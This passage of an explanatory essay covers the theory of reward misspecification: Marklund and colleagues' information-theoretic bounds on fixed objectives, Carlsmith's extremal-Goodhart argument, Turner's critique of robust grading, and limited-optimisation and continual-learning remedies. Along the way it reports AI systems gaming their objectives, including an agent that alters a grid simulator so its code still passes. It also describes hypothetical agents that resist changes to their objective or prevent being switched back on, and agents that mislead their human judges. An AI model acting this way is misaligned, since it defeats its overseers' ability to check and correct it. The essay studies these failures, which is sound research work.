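Many valuable tasks can be only partly checked by a program. A software fix should pass its tests, but it should also be readable and avoid breaking anything the tests don't cover. A legal answer should cite real cases, which a program can confirm in a database, and apply them properly, which takes judgement. For such tasks, developers can use written checks for the parts a program can verify and a learned judge for the rest. If they add the scores together, however, a model can make up for failing a check with a high score from the judge. Giving no reward unless the work passes the check prevents this, but it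 also makes a faulty check more harmful, because correct work that fails it then gets no reward.

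## Whether any fixed objective survives very strong optimisation (2024-2026)

Developers define a good result with an answer key, a rubric or a reward model, and a training algorithm or planner then searches for whatever scores best. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy ask what happens when the system doing this search is extremely capable. They combine the complexity of value with Goodhart's law and treat written and learned objectives alike. They conclude that a capable enough system with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want.

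The argument covers only objectives that score outcomes, regardless of how the system achieves them. It applies to rewarding a system for curing cancer, but not to training one to copy human doctors, because that scores the system's actions. People want outcome-based objectives because these let them reward a cure without knowing how to find one, but this also leaves the system free to use methods nobody has considered.

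### A useless robot and a dangerous one

In the model, a designer fixes the proxy U before the agent knows anything about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected U. An outcome is a complete record of what happens next. For an agent that maintains a company's software, this record would include every future request, log entry and test result. Each outcome has a true value V between −1 and 1.

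Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. One is a policy chosen without information about the environment or what people want. They call the best expected value of such a policy the contemporary value. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world much as it was.

The other baseline is a very capable agent with a meaningless goal. For example, a superintelligent robot might maximise a score that a random neural network computes from the robot's camera images. It would do everything it could to see high-scoring images, and the world it created might look nothing like ours. The researchers consider cases where this outcome is worth about zero and the contemporary value is much higher.

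A catastrophe here means an expected value below some threshold between these two baselines. The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value, in which case anything worse than having no AI system would count, not just human extinction.

Their main example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The proxy improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent making random changes would be much less dangerous, since it would struggle to get a single change accepted. Designers could patch this fault once they knew about it, but the researchers argue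 there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

### Counting the bits

The paper uses mutual information to measure how much information U must contain about V to keep the expected value above the threshold. Mutual information is the average number of bits learned about one quantity by observing another. If designers convey their wishes in a k-bit message, such as a program, a constitution or a file of human comparisons, the mutual information cannot exceed k.

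The answer also depends on attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about. Averaging this over all the environments the agent might face gives the expected attainability. Let a be the highest expected attainability of any outcome, t the threshold, and b the average value of optimising a meaningless goal plus half its standard deviation. Theorem 1 states that an expected value of at least t requires

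information about V in U ≥ (1/a) · D(t‖b), where

D(t‖b) = t · log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) · log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

D(t‖b) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability b. The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution, and that they are independent of what the environment makes possible.

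In the simplest version, every outcome is worth either 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe), and b is the share of outcomes that are safe. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe (b = 0.001, an invented figure), pointing to a safe outcome with certainty takes about 10 bits. Pointing to one that is safe half the time (t = 0.5, also invented) takes D(0.5‖0.001), or about 4 bits.

That would be easy if the designer knew which outcomes the agent could bring about. Someone who sends a friend to a shop without knowing what it stocks has to list substitutes, and the less likely the shop is to have each item, the longer the list must be. The factor 1/a is roughly the length of that list. If even the most attainable outcome has an expected attainability of one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

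| Highest expected attainability | Minimum information when t = 0.5 and b = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 500 kilobytes |
| 1 in a billion | 500 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 500 gigabytes |
| 1 in a billion billion | 500 million gigabytes |

The result is much less sensitive to b. Lowering b from one in 1,000 to one in a billion only raises D from about 4 bits to 14.

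### Is half a gigabyte a lot?

Half a gigabyte of code is far too much to write by hand, about 166,000 pages at 3 kilobytes a page. The hand-written reward for the backflip was around 200 characters long.

Collecting 4 billion bits for a learned objective looks manageable. A comparison between two outputs provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons, about 60,000 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues used for their summaries. At the 2017 price of the Atari labels, the comparisons would cost about $29 million, which a large AI company could afford. But those labels took a few seconds each, and judging a whole future would take much longer.

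Models also learn about values from ordinary text. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. Most of that text reveals nothing new about what people want, but half a gigabyte is only about one part in 120,000 of it.

Marklund and colleagues give a far larger estimate. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a list of alternatives might need millions or billions of outcomes. The total would be millions or billions of terabytes, more than any data collection could supply. The upper end is about 17 million times the size of DeepSeek's training text.

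Their estimate is only illustrative, and its size depends partly on what they count. The theorem requires enough information to pick out some safe outcome, not a full description of one, and most entries in a log don't affect whether the outcome is safe. For D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the share of safe outcomes would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That is conceivable if nearly all possible records are random noise, but then most of the information is used to rule out noise, which a system with any knowledge of the world should be able to do without a person's help.

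The same formula gives both half a gigabyte and a billion terabytes, which differ by a factor of two trillion. The theorem shows how the requirement grows as outcomes become harder to attain, but nobody has measured a or b for a real system. The paper's claim that the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on its estimates as well as its proof.

### When one outcome is evidence about another

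The assumption that outcomes have independent values is even more questionable. If it were true, someone who learned that one record of a coding agent's work was safe would learn nothing about another record that differed only by a timestamp. No learner could generalise, and a reward model would do no better than chance on summaries it had not seen, but OpenAI's did much better.

The assumption therefore rules out the main advantage of learning. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and partly relax the assumption in Theorem 2 by dividing outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The agent knows the groups from the start, so it can infer the value of every outcome in a group from one example. The bound has the same form, except that a is now the highest expected attainability of any group.

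A group is at least as attainable as any of its members, so the requirement can't rise, but the researchers doubt it would fall by much. They consider an environment without chance, in which each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and argue that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, an agent can bring about either every outcome in a group or none of them. The group is then no more attainable than a single outcome, so generalisation doesn't lower the requirement at all.

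This extreme case seems unlikely. A record with particular wording for every future customer request has almost no chance of being attainable, but some record in which the software works and the customers are satisfied is probably attainable. Suppose a group contains a million records, each attainable in one environment in a billion. If the records are all attainable in the same environments, the proxy still needs half a gigabyte. If each is attainable independently of the others, at least one is attainable in about one environment in 1,000, and the proxy needs only 500 bytes. The actual requirement is presumably between these two figures, which differ by a factor of a million.

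One group of outcomes, those in which the agent switches itself off and life goes on as before, may be attainable almost everywhere. If people value these outcomes about equally, the bound falls to a few bits, and a reward for switching off might meet the threshold. But such a system would be useless, and a strong maximiser might first make sure that nobody could switch it on again.

Theorem 2 is also too optimistic, because it takes the groups as given, while a real model has to work them out. The reward model for the robot hand treated real and apparent grasps as the same kind of outcome because the people judging the videos did. The paper leaves gradual similarity between outcomes and other forms of generalisation to future work, so the theorems do not yet show that a learned proxy must fail under strong optimisation.

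### Would the same argument condemn people?

The claim that values are fragile under optimisation predates these theorems by many years, and the most general argument for it is informal. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith states this argument in terms of extremal Goodhart. If slightly wrong values bear no relation to the true ones outside familiar situations, then the best outcome according to the wrong values is no better, according to the true ones, than an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to anyone. Marklund and colleagues likewise use the result of optimising a meaningless goal as their lower baseline.

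Carlsmith does not think this proves that values must be exactly right. The argument needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down, which he says requires much more work. The size of the search also matters. A system whose idea of honesty is slightly off would probably do most office jobs much as people hoped. The difference becomes dangerous only if the system gains the power to rearrange the world to fit that idea.

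His main concern is that the argument sets no limit on how small a difference in values can be and still be disastrous, and people's values differ too. Some of his friends would happily accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of wonderful experiences in a simulation. Yudkowsky used both as examples of futures that had lost nearly everything of value. If these friends still held their views after reflection, then from Yudkowsky's point of view they would be as dangerous as paperclip maximisers. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might split into factions over what the best pleasure is, and each faction would find the others' ideal futures worthless.

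Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share the same stations in the middle of the city, so a passenger going a short way can take any of them, but further out they end in different towns. Similarly, under both religious and secular moralities, people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but taken to extremes these moralities would lead to very different worlds.

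The usual reply is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough, which Carlsmith calls a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Shared genes and upbringing make people more like each other than like machines, but nobody has shown that they are alike enough to agree. Many people also care most about themselves and their own families, so their goals conflict with other people's even if they agree on what a good life is.

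Taken to its limit, the argument implies that each person should trust nobody else with the future, not even their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Their only safe option would be to become dictator at once. Carlsmith presents this as a warning about the argument. He believes a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips.

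If he is right about that, something must limit the damage that small differences in values do, and it may do so for some AI systems too. The limit may come from people's wishes saturating. Someone who has secured a good life for their family may have little further use for resources and be glad to let others pursue different goals. Carlsmith asks whether designers could give an AI system values that also saturate, much as Armstrong gave his robot rewards with diminishing returns.

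People with different values can live together partly because they have to bargain. It is less clear that bargaining would lead to a good future if none of the parties had the right values. If 100 AI systems with slightly wrong values each took a hundredth of the world's resources and optimised their own share without restraint, the result would be 100 smaller failures instead of one large one.

### Does a trained agent look for the highest score?

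The theorems and the extremal Goodhart argument assume an agent that finds whatever its objective scores highest. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, had already challenged this assumption in 2022 in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He criticised a plan in which developers build an objective that captures what people want, train a system with it, and get the system to care only about scoring well. That plan needs what he calls robust grading, meaning a score with no errors that a very capable agent could exploit. He was 95% confident that any objective for a real task would contain such errors.

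Turner concluded that developers should not try to remove every error from the score, calling robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". In his main example, developers want a system that makes diamonds. A system trained to care about how many diamonds an expert thinks its plan will produce has a reason to mislead the expert, while one trained to care about diamonds gains nothing by doing so. People planning an evening out compare their options and choose the most promising, but they do it to have fun, not to find the plan they would rate highest.

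On this view, the score used in training is a tool for shaping the system, and the system need not adopt the score as its goal. Turner compares it to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. Many reinforcement learning methods adjust a model in proportion to

score × (the direction that makes the behaviour just produced more likely).

A behaviour that never occurs during training has no effect, however high its score would have been. DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced over five million answers in training. If a model wrote some exploit only once in a trillion answers, the chance of it appearing at all in a run of that length would be roughly one in 200,000.

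That calculation holds the model's behaviour fixed, but training changes it. If a mild version of an exploit is common and scores well, training makes it more common, and stronger versions then appear. This is presumably how a summariser ended up begging for help in nearly every summary, and how a traffic agent learned to stop a car on the slip road. Neither system had to search through all possible plans. A score used in training therefore has to be reasonably accurate wherever training might lead, though it can have errors elsewhere.

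Turner also doubts that the complexity of human values is the main obstacle. Researchers have failed to write a safe objective even for making diamonds, or for copying a strawberry and doing nothing else. If complexity were the problem, he argues, these goals should have been much easier. The strawberry example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system told to do "nothing else" has to know which side effects matter to people, and that involves much of the complexity of human values.

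Critics have two replies. The first is that some systems do search for the highest score. Best-of-n sampling does so every time it runs, although its search is small. A planner that compares thousands of plans and carries out the highest-scoring one searches more widely. Capable systems will probably plan in a similar way, because people want them to find solutions that people would miss. In these systems, any error in the score matters if the search can reach it.

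The other reply is that a system which cares directly about something may care about the wrong thing. If the trainers of the diamond-making system mistake photographs for diamonds a few times and reward it for them, it may come to value pictures of diamonds, and a capable agent will pursue that goal just as effectively. The result looks the same to its designers as if it had exploited its score, even though the system is pursuing what it values.

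Turner is right that an imperfect score need not lead to an agent that exploits it, but his objection doesn't give developers a way to tell which values a system has acquired. An agent that wants diamonds may ordinarily behave the same way as one that wants pictures of diamonds.

Marklund and colleagues concede part of his point. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy the model with fixed parameters, so it is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it. They leave open whether it might still behave as if it were.

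### Optimising a little

If strong optimisation of a fixed proxy is dangerous, weak optimisation may still be useful. Theorem 3, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law, concerns an agent that starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and then maximises

λ · (expected U) − KL(new policy‖starting policy).

λ is the optimisation pressure, and at λ = 0 the agent stays where it started. By the theorem, for any information budget above zero, some proxy within that budget and some λ above zero give a higher expected V than the contemporary value. The only condition is that there is some chance the starting policies differ in true value.

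The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of V plus independent random noise. At λ = 0, expected V rises at a rate equal to that multiple times the average variance of true value among the starting policies. Suppose half the starting policies are worth 1 and half are worth 0, so the variance is 0.25, and the multiple is 0.1. Expected V then initially rises by 0.025 per unit of λ. The noise does not affect this initial slope because it is as likely to raise the proxy score of a bad policy as that of a good one.

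This modest result shows that a suitable proxy exists, not that any given reward model is suitable, and the improvement may be tiny. It also doesn't identify where V stops rising, so developers have to find that point by other means, such as checking outputs as they go or using the limits behind χ² penalties and quantilisers. The theorem's starting policies are harmless because they encode no knowledge, but developers of language models start from a system that already encodes a great deal, so staying close to the starting point is only as safe as that system is.

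### Asking again once the options are known

Limiting optimisation also limits what a system can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest a second remedy, in which the agent keeps learning what people want after it starts work. It could learn from feedback people give as they watch it act, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and pick up further evidence of people's wishes from its surroundings. The researchers call this a candidate approach and offer no proofs about it.

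The paper's model suggests why asking a person during the task could help so much. The proxy needed half a gigabyte (4 billion bits) because the designer had to prepare for a billion possible situations without knowing which would arise. Suppose instead that the agent has learned which outcomes it can bring about, and that one in 1,000 of them is safe. If it proposes them at random and a person answers yes or no to each, about 700 proposals are enough for a 50% chance of finding a safe one, the same threshold used for the proxy.

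This assumes that the person judges every proposal correctly. As with a faulty check on hard problems, someone who wrongly approves even 1 in 100 unsafe proposals will mostly approve unsafe ones. An agent that chooses its proposals to win approval could do even worse, because it would favour the ones that mislead people.

People also have to answer before the agent does anything irreversible, and the agent has to accept the answers. An agent that maximises its current proxy has a reason to prevent changes to it, because a future with a different objective will usually score lower on that proxy. If the agent instead treats people's answers as evidence about V, it has a reason to ask for more of them. But it still needs a rule for interpreting the answers that accounts for how often people are mistaken and when someone has misled them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an agent cannot learn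 that rule from behaviour alone.

Continued learning therefore replaces a fixed list of what people want with a fixed method for finding out. The method can be much shorter than the list, but errors in it are harder to correct because the agent uses the same method to interpret the corrections. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for regular updates assumed an agent that moves slowly and accepts the updates. Marklund and colleagues leave to future work the question of when continual updating would avert a catastrophe with a far more capable agent.
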